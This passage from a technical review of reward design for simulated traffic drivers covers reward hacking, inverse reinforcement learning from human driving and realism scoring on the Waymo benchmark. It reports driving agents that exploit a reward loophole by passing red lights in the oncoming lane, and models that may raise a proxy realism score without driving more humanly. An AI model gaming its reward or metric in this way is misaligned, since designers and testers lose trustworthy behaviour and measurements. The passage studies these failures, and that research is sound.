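The reference policy scores 0 in both worst cases because of the rescaling. All three trained policies earned a higher true reward than the reference, and ORPO earned the highest. The new methods give up some reward in this case to lose less in others. But a trained policy whose worst case is below 0 can still do worse than the reference. Only the linear method stayed above 0, and only for weighted sums of the three features it was given. When Liu and colleagues replaced speed with journey time, which the true reward uses, the linear method's worst case fell to −0.12.

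The designer also has to choose $r$ without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values and selected 0.3, which had the best worst case and turned out to work well. But of the eight values from 0.1 to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy with a higher true reward than the reference. The other six led to reward hacking as Liu and colleagues define it, although the method is meant to prevent it.

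If the reference for a simulated driver is a copy of the Intelligent Driver Model, staying close to it would discourage the unusual behaviour a tester may want. To simulate an impatient driver, the reference would also have to drive impatiently.

### Traffic rules that the reward left out

Sisask and colleagues examined what drivers trained by self-play had learned about traffic rules. They trained two neural networks on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. The reward covered waypoints, collisions, leaving the road, red lights, harsh acceleration, keeping to the lane and moving forwards. For testing, they set all the reward weights to the highest values used in training.

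On a standard set of CARLA routes, both networks had driving scores of about 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues then watched recordings to find out why.

Of 110 red-light violations inspected for one of the networks, a Transformer, about 84 per cent happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. The agent had learned a different definition of running a red light from the one used in the test. Its training reward penalised touching a red stop line, whereas CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not fully inside the intersection when the light turns red.

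The other 16 per cent were reward hacking. In the training simulator, the red line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the car could avoid the penalty by passing the line in the oncoming lane. At the weights used for testing, the penalty for crossing the red line is 1. If the simulator compares the car's direction with that of the oncoming lane, the penalty for facing the wrong way is about 0.025 per step, or 0.25 per second. A detour of less than four seconds would then be penalized less than driving straight through the light.

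Not every agent will necessarily use a loophole in its reward. Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe its reward handled traffic lights in much the same way. They suggest an extra penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

The researchers deliberately left out a penalty for failing to stop at stop signs because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish these signs from the much more common yield signs. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent, the driver had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it created a dangerous situation.

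They also set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of them, even though the stop line was on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the drivers, the outcome changed in only one encounter, so the drivers had learned to avoid each other without learning who had priority.

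The driver also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39 per cent of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove across in front in 15 per cent. It was much better at choosing lanes, and turned from the wrong one in only 1 of 128 tests. But it changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns.

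In these tests, the researchers judged the driver against traffic rules, not against recorded human driving. A separate benchmark that started from recorded human drives allows a limited comparison with people. The Transformer drove 20 per cent farther than the recorded drivers by one of the benchmark's measures of distance and 62 per cent farther by the other. This is consistent with driving more hurriedly than most people do, although the reward had no term for imitating them.

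Reward conditioning produced different driving styles. Drivers settled close to the lane position their setting favoured, up to 30 centimetres to either side. Drivers with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. A tester who chose penalty settings of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 to represent three levels of care would get three drivers who left the road equally often.

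Collisions depended on both drivers' settings. Pairs in which both drivers had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. About 19 per cent of random pairs would include at least one such driver, but 49 per cent of collisions involved one. The other driver's setting made little difference. The researchers suggest this may be because one careful driver has only a limited ability to prevent a collision.

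### How people write rewards

All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues designed their rewards by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until it behaved acceptably.

A reward designed this way may work only under the conditions in which the designer tested it. If simulated traffic is sparse, for example, a weak penalty for short gaps may look sufficient because the driver rarely gets close to another car. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward. In Pan and colleagues' Atari experiment, the true reward at first rose with the proxy but fell after further training, so a designer who checked only the early results would have approved the proxy.

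Trial and error is still reasonable for reward-shaping terms that only help the agent learn, or when watching the agent shows the designer that the original goal was wrong. For example, a tester may not realise that an "impatient" driver should still slow down for a lorry until a trained agent fails to.

Even reinforcement-learning experts write rewards with oversights and inaccuracies, according to Rani and colleagues, who cite a 2023 study by Booth and others, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The study's subtitle names two problems, overfitting and invalid task specifications.

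Rani and colleagues were surprised to find that non-experts are as good with rewards as with goals. Participants had to write a goal or reward that would produce a given behaviour, and to predict whether a behaviour could result from a given goal or reward. But the tasks were simple and every action had a predictable result, so the study gives little evidence of whether someone could foresee the effect of seven weights in dense traffic.

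Their definitions are useful for driving, though. An objective is underspecified if some unintended behaviour would satisfy it equally well. "Join the motorway without crashing" is underspecified as a description of an impatient driver, because a cautious driver does that too. An objective is overspecified if a shorter one would single out the same behaviour.

They also argue that rewards can express some behaviours that goals cannot. A planner that always takes the shortest route to its goal never makes an unnecessary detour, but a reward can make such a detour optimal. However, their proof uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. This shows that a reward can permit the detour, but it doesn't show that a designer can write a reward that makes only the detour optimal.

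### What the wrong driver does to a test

A simulated driver that is more reckless than the designer intended can cause crashes that no vehicle could avoid. Suppose it cuts in 5 metres ahead of the vehicle under test while travelling 8 m/s slower. If the vehicle under test reacts in half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², the gap would have to shrink by 8 metres before the two speeds match, so the vehicle will hit the simulated car unless it can steer around it.

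A reward can unintentionally produce a driver that gains by hitting other cars. In Sisask and colleagues' system, a driver with a collision weight of 0.05 loses only 0.1 for hitting a car at 10 m/s, and the drive continues. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, so the driver gains by pushing through another car if it would otherwise miss the waypoint. Such a driver may be useful for training, where the researchers wanted varied traffic, but in a safety test it would represent hardly any real drivers.

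Unavoidable crashes also make real improvements harder to detect. Suppose a software update halves the share of drives in which the vehicle under test causes a crash, from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent. The expected difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance after about 4,600 drives with each version. If simulated drivers ram the vehicle in another 3 per cent of drives whatever it does, and the tester counts every crash, each version needs about 40,000 drives.

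Counting only crashes that are the simulated driver's fault would help, but the rules can assign fault to the wrong vehicle. Under BehaviorBench's rule for stationary cars, for example, if a simulated driver freezes in the middle of a turn because its training failed, the vehicle behind may be blamed for hitting it.

A simulated driver that gives way too readily can make the vehicle under test look safer than it is. Suppose the vehicle wrongly pulls out in front of traffic on a main road in 10 per cent of encounters. If human drivers failed to brake in time on a tenth of those occasions, 1 per cent of encounters would end in a crash. If the simulated drivers always braked in time, the test would record no crashes. Sisask and colleagues' simulated drivers could hide this fault, since the one on the main road often gave way when it had priority.

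Self-driving software that trains among such drivers may also learn to rely on their cooperation. Sisask and colleagues think this happened to their policies. In CARLA, where the other cars were less accommodating, their driver sometimes started to overtake while another car was approaching, and both cars braked and then stayed where they were.

Testers are more likely to notice a reckless driver than an obliging one, because each crash gives them a recording to investigate. To find a fault that an obliging driver has hidden, they have to check how hard the other cars braked in drives that ended safely.

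## Using human driving data to set or correct the reward

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error are guessing how people trade speed against safety. Recordings of human driving can replace some of that guesswork, and they contain habits a designer might never think to reward. Gigaflow's policy learned without such recordings. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that simulated drivers trained only among copies of themselves have no reason to prefer one side of the road and may drive closer together than human reaction times allow.

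People also don't maximise a designer's formula exactly. Sarkar (2022), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, compared thirty models of decision-making with recordings of cars turning at a busy intersection. In the type of model that fitted best, each driver assumes everyone else obeys the traffic rules and chooses the best response. Even this type predicted manoeuvres with a mean accuracy of only 75 per cent.

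Recordings of human driving can also lack what a tester needs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks*, Emuna, Borowsky and Biess (2020) had four people drive a simulated road with barricades. Two had trouble staying in lane, so the researchers used one steadier participant as their expert. Their reward compared the agent's speed and position at each point on the road with the expert's, and added hand-written penalties for abrupt control and for crashing. A tester who wanted to simulate a poor driver would have needed the recordings they left out. Even those would show only what a person did at each point on that road, and wouldn't provide a parameter for a trait such as impatience that the tester could adjust. A reward built from stated goals does have adjustable parameters, but someone has to find the right values for them.

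### Working backwards from driving to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. Huang, Lv and Wu (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a separate reward to each of 100 drivers on a stretch of US Highway 101. For each five seconds of driving, they generated trajectories the driver could have taken, with different final speeds and lanes. In the simulation, cars behind braked if the driver pulled in front of them.

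The reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of seven features, each scaled to between 0 and 1: departure from the desired speed, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, jerk, closeness to the car ahead, closeness to the car behind, and the speed other drivers lose because of the manoeuvre. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person usually chooses trajectories with high rewards, but not always. With $M$ candidate trajectories, the probability of choosing trajectory $\zeta$ is

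$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^{\top}f_\zeta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\theta^{\top}f_{\zeta_j}}}$$

where $f_\zeta$ contains the trajectory's total for each feature and $\theta$ contains the driver's weights.

Suppose a driver can pull in now or wait, and the reward depends only on lost time and closeness to other cars. Pulling in gives a total of 1 unit of lost time and 3 of closeness, while waiting gives 4 and 1. With a weight of −1 on each, the rewards are −4 and −5, and the driver pulls in 73 per cent of the time. If the weight on lost time is changed to −0.5, the rewards are −3.5 and −3, and the driver pulls in only 38 per cent of the time. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. If the recorded driver gets closer to other cars than the current weights predict, the algorithm reduces the penalty for closeness.

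Huang and colleagues measured how far the predicted position was from the real one after five seconds, using the best of the three most probable trajectories. The average error was 1.7 metres with personal rewards, 2.3 with one reward for all drivers, and 3.6 with the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing rule. But they cut each recording of 50 to 70 seconds into 50 five-second stretches, which overlap, so they tested the personal rewards partly on driving they had used to fit them.

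The seven features resemble the merging driver's leaf goals, so a designer could use the fitted weights for speed, gap and smoothness. The designer would still have to supply the collision penalty, because before fitting the weights the researchers discarded every candidate that crashed or left the road.

Larger weights also describe a more consistent driver. Doubling both weights in the first version of the example raises the probability of pulling in from 73 to 88 per cent. An agent trained only to maximise this reward would pull in every time with either set of weights, and normalising the weights, as GO4RES does, would also remove the difference. Huang and colleagues showed that their rewards predict a person's next five seconds of driving. Siebinga and colleagues tested the separate question of whether a car that acts on a recovered reward drives like the person it was recovered from,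 as the next section describes.

### Why the same driving can fit several rewards

Several rewards may explain the same recorded driving. On an empty road, any weight on following distance fits, because the driver never has to give anything up to keep a gap. If a driver always accelerates hard to gain speed, the recording cannot show whether the driver values speed highly or doesn't mind the jolt. Potential-based shaping also changes a reward without changing the best policy. The maximum-entropy method deals with this ambiguity by choosing the probabilities that match the recorded feature averages while assuming as little else as possible. This gives a definite prediction, but it doesn't prove that the driver has the preferences in the inferred reward.

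Mixing drivers with different styles causes a further problem. Suppose half the drivers always follow at 0.8 seconds and half at 2.0 seconds, and the candidate headways are 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0 seconds. If headway is the only feature, the method only has to match the average, 1.4 seconds. A weight of zero achieves this because it makes all five headways equally likely. The recovered reward then describes a driver with no preference about headway, although every driver in the data had a strong one.

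Huang and colleagues' shared reward predicted whether a driver would speed up or slow down about as well as the personal rewards did, but it was worse at predicting the exact path. A designer could group similar drivers, fit a reward to each group, and use the weights as settings for a conditioned policy, so that a label like "impatient" would be based on measured driving. This seems promising, but the researchers did not try it.

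### How drivers combine safety and progress

In the comparison of thirty models, Sarkar combined the goals using weights fixed in advance. A later chapter of the thesis estimates the weights from what drivers do, by looking for weights that would have made the observed choice the best one available. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) published a revised version of that chapter as *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*.

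In their example, a driver wants to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Utilities here run from −1 to 1.

| Choice | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If $w$ is the weight on safety and $1-w$ the weight on progress, waiting is the best choice when

$$0.5w+0.1(1-w)\ge -0.9w+1.0(1-w)$$

which means that $w$ is at least 0.39. Any weight from 0.39 to 1 therefore explains why the driver waited. From this range, the method selects the weight that gives the chosen action its highest utility, which is 1. If the driver had turned, it would have selected 0. A single choice can thus make an ordinary driver look completely cautious or completely reckless.

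More choices narrow the range. Suppose the same driver turns on another occasion, when turning has a safety score of −0.2 and the other scores are unchanged. The weight must then be at most 0.56, so the two choices together place it between 0.39 and 0.56, provided the driver's preferences haven't changed.

Drivers may use a safety threshold instead of a weighted sum, judging any action above the threshold only by its progress. Sarkar and colleagues estimate this threshold too. In the example, any threshold of −0.9 or higher explains why the driver waits, so the wait can't show whether the driver uses weights or a threshold. A turn is also ambiguous, because the driver may care little about safety or may expect the oncoming car to slow down. The researchers therefore estimate the weights separately for drivers who respond to what others are likely to do and drivers who consider only the best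 or worst possible outcome.

Sarkar concludes that how people combine safety and progress varies with the person and the situation. In tests on three datasets, using data to estimate this combination significantly improved predictions under every model of reasoning used. Fixed weights may therefore not describe a driver equally well at every junction.

A designer could instead make the weights depend on the situation. Sarkar and colleagues train a regression tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the weights from factors such as speed and the traffic situation. They use the tree to predict manoeuvres. If it set the weights in a reward, and fast drivers tended to put less weight on safety, an agent could reduce the penalty for unsafe driving by speeding up. It would be safer to base the weights on things the driver can't control, such as the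 type of junction.

### Keeping a simple reward and penalising unusual behaviour

Cornelisse and Vinitsky don't try to recover human preferences. They keep a very simple reward and penalise the agent for behaving differently from people. Their method, HR-PPO, adds this penalty to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. They first train a reference policy, $\tau$, to copy recorded actions, and then train the agent's policy, $\pi$, by self-play to maximise

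$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)\Big]$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a\tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return, as before. The second formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two policies' action probabilities at each step $t$. It is zero when the agent chooses every action as often as the reference does, and grows as their choices differ more. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is.

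The reward is 1 if the agent reaches the recorded driver's final position within eight seconds, and 0 otherwise. Cornelisse and Vinitsky deliberately left out safe distances and traffic rules so that these would come from the human data. In 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on, the results were as follows:

| Surrounding cars | Outcome | Self-play without the penalty | HR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
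| Copies of the agent | Reached the goal | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| Copies of the agent | Collided | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Replayed recordings | Reached the goal | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| Replayed recordings | Collided | 27.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty helped most when the other cars replayed recorded human driving. Replayed cars can't react, so this is only indirect evidence of how the agents would cope with human drivers. In the training scenes, HR-PPO agents stayed about 60 per cent closer to the recorded paths than agents without the penalty.

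The reference policy learned from just 30 minutes of driving. All of it came from the self-driving test vehicles that collected the data, because their positions were recorded more accurately than those of other cars. These vehicles may not have driven like ordinary motorists. Cornelisse and Vinitsky doubt whether the penalty can make up for everything missing from the reward.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger reference, a version of the imitation model SMART that sees the whole scene, while the agent sees only what is within 50 metres. It adds two terms to the agent's training. One rewards each action by the logarithm of its probability under the reference, and the other is a KL penalty with the two policies in the opposite order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$.

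The order affects which departures from human driving are penalized most. Suppose people hesitate 10 per cent of the time and the agent only 0.1 per cent. The divergence is 0.37 in HR-PPO's order and 0.10 in SPACeR's. If the agent hesitates 10 per cent of the time and people only 0.1 per cent, the figures swap. HR-PPO thus penalizes an agent more for omitting a human habit, while SPACeR penalizes it more for adding an unusual one. SPACeR's order could therefore be more restrictive for a tester who wants an unusual driver.

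On Waymo's realism score, explained below, SPACeR reached 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for HR-PPO. The best imitation model scored 0.766, but SPACeR's agents ran about ten times faster. Most of the improvement came from the KL penalty, which raised the score from 0.70 to 0.73 when added to the goal reward. Adding the probability reward instead gave 0.69. If people turn left 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent, an agent can maximise the probability reward by always turning left, whereas the KL penalty favours a mix of both. Chang and colleagues could remove the reward for reaching a destination without lowering realism.

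A goal-based reward could replace the simple ones in these experiments. The stated goals would then determine the driver's purpose and style, and the penalty would supply habits the designer had overlooked. For a single decision under SPACeR's KL penalty, with strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference closes up to a short gap 1 per cent of the time and otherwise keeps an ordinary one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. For the agent to close up half the time, doing so must earn an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 99, or 0.46. The designer can use this to estimate whether an impatient setting is strong enough to move the agent away from the reference's usual behaviour. The formula also leaves the agent somewhat inconsistent, like the drivers in the maximum-entropy model.

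Neither experiment included different driving styles. With a single reference, the penalty would probably pull the impatient and cautious drivers towards the same average. Training a separate reference on recordings of each group might prevent this, if there are enough recordings of impatient drivers.

### Scoring realism

The Waymo challenge presented by Montali and colleagues scores how well simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. For each recorded scene, the simulator produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring program measures features such as speed at every tenth of a second and sorts the values into bins. For each car and feature, it calculates what share of the simulated values falls into each bin. It then looks up the shares for the bins that contain the recorded values. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score as

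$$\mathrm{RMM}=\sum_{d}w_d\left[\prod_{(a,t)\in V}\hat P_{d,a}\big(k^*_{d,a,t}\big)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

where $k^*_{d,a,t}$ is the bin containing the recorded value of feature $d$ for road user $a$ at time $t$, $\hat P$ is the share of simulated values in that bin, and $V$ is the set of all road users and moments scored. The bracket is a geometric mean. If a recorded car spends half its time in a speed bin with 40 per cent of the simulated values and half in one with 10 per cent, its speed score is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.1}$, or 0.2.

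Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights for 2025:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Collision | 0.25 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 |
| Forward speed and acceleration | 0.05 each |
| Turning speed and acceleration | 0.05 each |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 |
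| Running a red light | 0.05 |

Even a perfect simulator would score below 1. If a recorded car spends half its time in each of two speed bins, the simulator gets only 0.5 for that car's speed, even when all 32 simulated versions repeat the recording exactly. Ahmadi and colleagues scored the recordings from a sample of scenes against themselves and found a ceiling of 0.829.

The score measures relatively little of driving style. Collisions and leaving the road determine half of it, while forward speed and acceleration determine only a tenth. It also does not depend on the order of events, so a driver who brakes early and speeds up late can get the same speed score as one who does the reverse.

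Chang and colleagues also found misleading scores. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park while the simulated car went straight. The simulated car stayed on the road but got a low map score because it didn't match the recording. If sensor errors make a recorded car appear to collide or leave the road, a simulator scores better by repeating the error.

### Training on the realism score

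Two groups have used this score as a reward to fine-tune SMART. Pei and colleagues train their version, SMART-R1, to copy recordings, then with reinforcement learning, then on recordings again. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the reward is the realism score minus 0.77, roughly the model's average score before that stage. Training makes the actions in a simulated scene more likely if the scene scores above 0.77 and less likely if it scores below. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

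SMART-R1 scored 0.7858, the highest on Waymo's leaderboard at the time of submission. The same type of model, fine-tuned only on recordings, had scored 0.7846. In a test on 2 per cent of the validation scenes, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.7734 to 0.7740, and the final training on recordings raised it to 0.7746. Judging by the standard errors that Ahmadi and colleagues report for the full set, a score from so few scenes has a standard error of about 0.002. Using the same scenes for each comparison reduces the uncertainty, but the gains are still very small.

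Ahmadi and colleagues address the problem that one score for a whole set of simulated drives doesn't show which drives were realistic. Their method, RLFTSim, removes each drive in turn and recalculates the score. With $N$ drives, drive $i$ receives

$$R_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{RMM}_{-j}-\mathrm{RMM}_{-i}$$

where $\mathrm{RMM}_{-i}$ is the score without drive $i$. Suppose removing the second of four drives lowers the score to 0.76, while removing any other gives 0.78. The average is 0.775, so the second drive receives 0.015 and each of the others −0.005. A drive can therefore earn reward by adding realistic behaviour that the others lack.

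RLFTSim raised SMART's score from 0.7824 to 0.7867. Ahmadi and colleagues gave every model full marks for obeying traffic lights. With the same adjustment, SMART-R1's lower score would also rise to about 0.7867. On the sample of scenes used to find the ceiling, RLFTSim closed about 9 per cent of the gap between the original model and the ceiling, and the collision rate fell from 5.7 to 4.5 per cent.

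Both groups judge their models mainly by the score they trained them to increase. Testing on new scenes shows that the models did not just memorise the training scenes, but a model could still learn habits that raise the score without making its driving more human. Reinforcement learning raised the realism score in both cases, but the distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated one also rose slightly, from 1.398 to 1.422 metres for SMART-R1 and from 1.302 to 1.315 metres for RLFTSim. This doesn't prove that the models exploited the score because, as Ahmadi and colleagues argue, a car that has left the recorded path may have no realistic reason to return to it abruptly. But they also call the score a proxy for realism and suggest that scores may be levelling off partly because the measure is flawed.

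A designer could use such a score to choose the weights of a goal-based reward, by training agents with different weights and keeping the weights that produce driving closest to the recordings. To represent impatient drivers, the designer would need recordings of impatient drivers, since matching general traffic would favour typical driving. Neither group has tested this.

Ahmadi and colleagues, however, combined the realism reward with a stated goal, giving 90 per cent of the weight to realism and 10 per cent to reaching a chosen destination. In the most successful version, the share of road users that missed their destination fell from 16.6 to 9.2 per cent, while the realism score fell only from 0.7830 to 0.7819. A preference for short gaps could replace the destination goal in the same formula, but it might reduce realism more because it would change how the car drives throughout the journey.

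## Checking that a trained agent drives in the intended style

An agent with a high Waymo realism score resembles ordinary traffic but may not drive in the style a test needs. The tester has to check separately whether the agent achieves the goals in its reward, shows the intended style, and resembles people who drive that way, because an agent can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two.

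### Scoring the goals while the agent drives

The utility functions used to train the agent can keep running after training, as in the monitoring systems that Chan and colleagues build on. For the merging driver, the tester would log the scores for speed, gap, smoothness and contact at every step.

Scoring each goal separately shows which one the agent neglects. Averages over a drive can still hide a short lapse. For example, an agent that scores 1 for its gap during 57 seconds of a one-minute drive and 0 during the other 3 averages 0.95. The lowest score and the time spent below a chosen level show such lapses more clearly.

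The tester can compare the agent's return with that of an example drive in the intended style, either scripted or driven by hand. This is a better standard than a score of 1 on every goal, which an impatient driver should not reach because its reward is higher when it gives up some of the gap for speed. If the agent's return is well below the example's, the agent has not learned the behaviour that earns a high reward, and there is little point in judging its style yet.

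This check cannot detect a mistake in the utility functions, such as the merging driver's gap score, which ignores the car behind. Suppose the simulated driver joins the motorway at 27 m/s, 1.6 seconds behind the car ahead, with a jerk of 1 m/s³. Under the functions used earlier, the driver scores 0.80 for speed and 1 for gap, smoothness and avoiding contact, despite pulling in 6 metres in front of a car travelling at 33 m/s. If the driver behind takes half a second to react, 3 metres remain, and they must brake at 6 m/s² to avoid a crash. Scoring another thousand drives in the same way would not reveal the problem, but measuring the headway of the car behind, which is 0.18 seconds here, would.

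### Measures that the reward leaves out

A test of driving style needs measures that the agent was not trained to improve. For the merging driver, these could include the headway it leaves for the car behind, how hard other drivers have to brake, and how often it lets another car go first. Before looking at the results, the tester should write down which agent they expect to score higher on each measure, because otherwise they could interpret almost any difference between two agents as a difference in style.

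Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, provide a useful list of measures. They train a self-driving model among nearby cars that react to it. Each of these cars gets a behaviour category, such as aggressive or cautious, and one of eight planners to match. A "behaviour descriptor" summarises each planned drive by eight numbers:

- mean forward acceleration
- mean jerk
- the shortest time to collision
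- distance from the centre of the lane
- the timing of any lane change
- whether the car stays on the drivable area
- whether it drives in the permitted direction
- whether it obeys traffic lights

However, Yasarla and colleagues also reward the planners for differing on these numbers. If $\Gamma_i$ is the descriptor of planner $i$'s drive, scaled so that no single number dominates, the diversity reward is

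$$D=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\lVert\Gamma_i-\Gamma_j\rVert_1$$

where $N$ is 8 and the double bars add up the absolute differences between two descriptors. After this training, a difference in jerk or time to collision shows that the reward worked, but it is weak evidence of style.

The formula also doesn't depend on which planner has which habit. Suppose the aggressive planner scores 0.8 for jerk and 0.2 for time to collision, and the cautious one scores 0.2 and 0.8. The distance between them is 1.2, and it would still be 1.2 if they swapped habits, so that the cautious planner drove jerkily and close to other cars. A difference in obeying traffic lights also counts as much as an equal difference in jerk, although a tester may want every driver to stop at red.

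Adding the diversity reward raised the self-driving car's driving score from 83.4 to 85.2 in closed-loop tests. The variety seems to have helped the car learn, but the higher score doesn't establish that the planner labelled "aggressive" drives aggressively. To test that with the eight descriptors, a tester would have to leave them out of the reward and predict the direction of each difference.

### How large and how steady the difference is

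Even a difference in the right direction may be too small to matter. *PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026) provides human data that help judge its size. Fifteen people drove routes in the CARLA driving simulator three times each, following a different instruction each time, in random order. They were told to keep a low speed and yield whenever possible (conservative), to drive safely at a reasonable speed (neutral), or to tailgate, cut off merging vehicles, and drive as fast as possible without crashing (aggressive). Average speed rose from 9.8 mph in the conservative style to 13.2 in the neutral and 17.5 in the aggressive. Differences between people or roads cannot explain the increase, because each person drove the same routes in every style.

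Srewa and colleagues then built an agent that looks up similar moments in the recordings of the chosen style and uses them as examples. They compared it with Drive My Way and SimLingo. Drive My Way trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with reward weights that a language model proposes for each style. SimLingo is a driving model that received only the name of the style.

| Driver | Rise in speed, conservative to neutral | Rise in speed, conservative to aggressive |
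|---|---|---|
| People following instructions | 35% | 79% |
| PersonaDrive | 9% | 20% |
| Drive My Way | 3% | 25% |
| SimLingo, given the style's name | 2% | 6% |

The agents' styles appear to differ from one another much less than the instructed drivers' did, although the percentages are not strictly comparable because the agents and the people drove different routes. The main results cover speed, acceleration and smoothness but not following distance, so they don't show whether the aggressive agent learned to tailgate.

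Drive My Way's neutral driver is almost as slow as its conservative one, which a comparison of only the two extremes would miss. A tester can look for such uneven effects by changing one weight in several steps. As the weight on speed rises, the time the driver takes to merge should fall, or at least not rise. If the weight had no effect, three settings would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and five settings one time in 120. The effect may also level off, as it did when Sisask and colleagues raised the penalty for leaving the road.

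Chance during training can produce differences too. Two agents with identical rewards can drive differently because their training started from different random numbers. Testing one trained agent over ten thousand drives measures that agent precisely but doesn't show how another agent trained with the same reward would drive. If a conditioned policy provides both styles, the tester can train it five times and compare the styles within each run. If the style setting had no real effect, all five runs would still differ in the predicted direction about 3 per cent of the time.

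Finally, the agent has to keep its style in new situations. It may have memorised one slip road, or may appear assertive only because the cars it trained with always gave way. The tester should therefore vary the length of the slip road, the density of the traffic and the kinds of other drivers.

### Comparing the agent with recorded drivers

An agent can be consistently impatient in a way that no person is. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is one way to compare a model with recorded driving. For every value $x$ of some measure, it takes the share of recorded values at or below $x$, $S_n(x)$, and the share the model predicts, $H(x)$, and finds the largest difference:

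$$D=\max_x\,|H(x)-S_n(x)|$$

Suppose a model predicts headways under one second 70 per cent of the time, while the recorded driver has them 40 per cent of the time. If this is the largest difference, $D$ is 0.3. With 10 independent measurements, differences of up to about 0.41 are consistent with chance at the usual 5 per cent level, so the test does not reject the model. With 100 measurements the limit falls to about 0.13, and the test rejects the model.

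In *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, Albaba and Yildiz (2020) used the test on learned level-k drivers, each trained among drivers one level below. The reward covered crashes, speed, headway and effort. One version of the drivers observed distances and relative speeds in only three broad categories each, and another observed exact values. The recordings came from 2,168 drivers on US Highway 101 and 1,835 on Interstate 80.

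For each recorded driver, Albaba and Yildiz counted how often the person chose each of seven actions, such as braking hard or moving left, in each situation. They tested these frequencies against the learned driver's probabilities and calculated the share of situations in which the test did not reject the model. They left out situations that the person met fewer than three times, or fewer than five in a stricter version. For comparison, they also tested a random driver that chooses all seven actions equally often.

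| Recordings | Minimum visits | Exact observations | Broad categories | Random driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-101 | 3 | 76.7% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| US-101 | 5 | 72.7% | 34.8% | 20.5% |
| I-80 | 3 | 71.5% | 46.4% | 14.9% |
| I-80 | 5 | 64.5% | 41.9% | 6.3% |

The drivers with exact observations did far better than the random driver, but in the first row those with broad categories did only slightly better. The Interstate 80 results are the cleaner test, because Albaba and Yildiz used the Highway 101 data to set the categories and the strength of each action.

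A situation counts as "successfully" modelled when the test doesn't reject the model, which is easy to achieve if the person met the situation only three times. In *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with Traffic Data*, an earlier version of the work, Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge that so few visits make it hard for the test to fail even a "dumb" policy. A model with exactly the right probabilities should pass in at least 95 per cent of situations, so a pass rate of 77 per cent still leaves many mismatches. But successive moments in a recording are not independent, which makes the test reject too often. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring accuracy.

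The test also requires an order, and actions such as "move left" and "brake" have none. Suppose a person takes the same action on all three visits to a situation. If that action comes first in the list of seven, $D$ for the random driver is 0.86 and the test rejects the random driver. If the same action comes fourth, $D$ is only 0.43 and the test does not reject it. Headway and merging time have a natural order, so they avoid this problem.

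Albaba and Yildiz's trained agents all share one reward, and the recordings include every kind of driver, so the results don't concern any particular style. To test an impatient agent, a researcher could identify impatient drivers from one part of the recordings, then compare the agent with those same drivers in another part. The agent should match them better than an ordinary agent does.

### Which manoeuvre, then how

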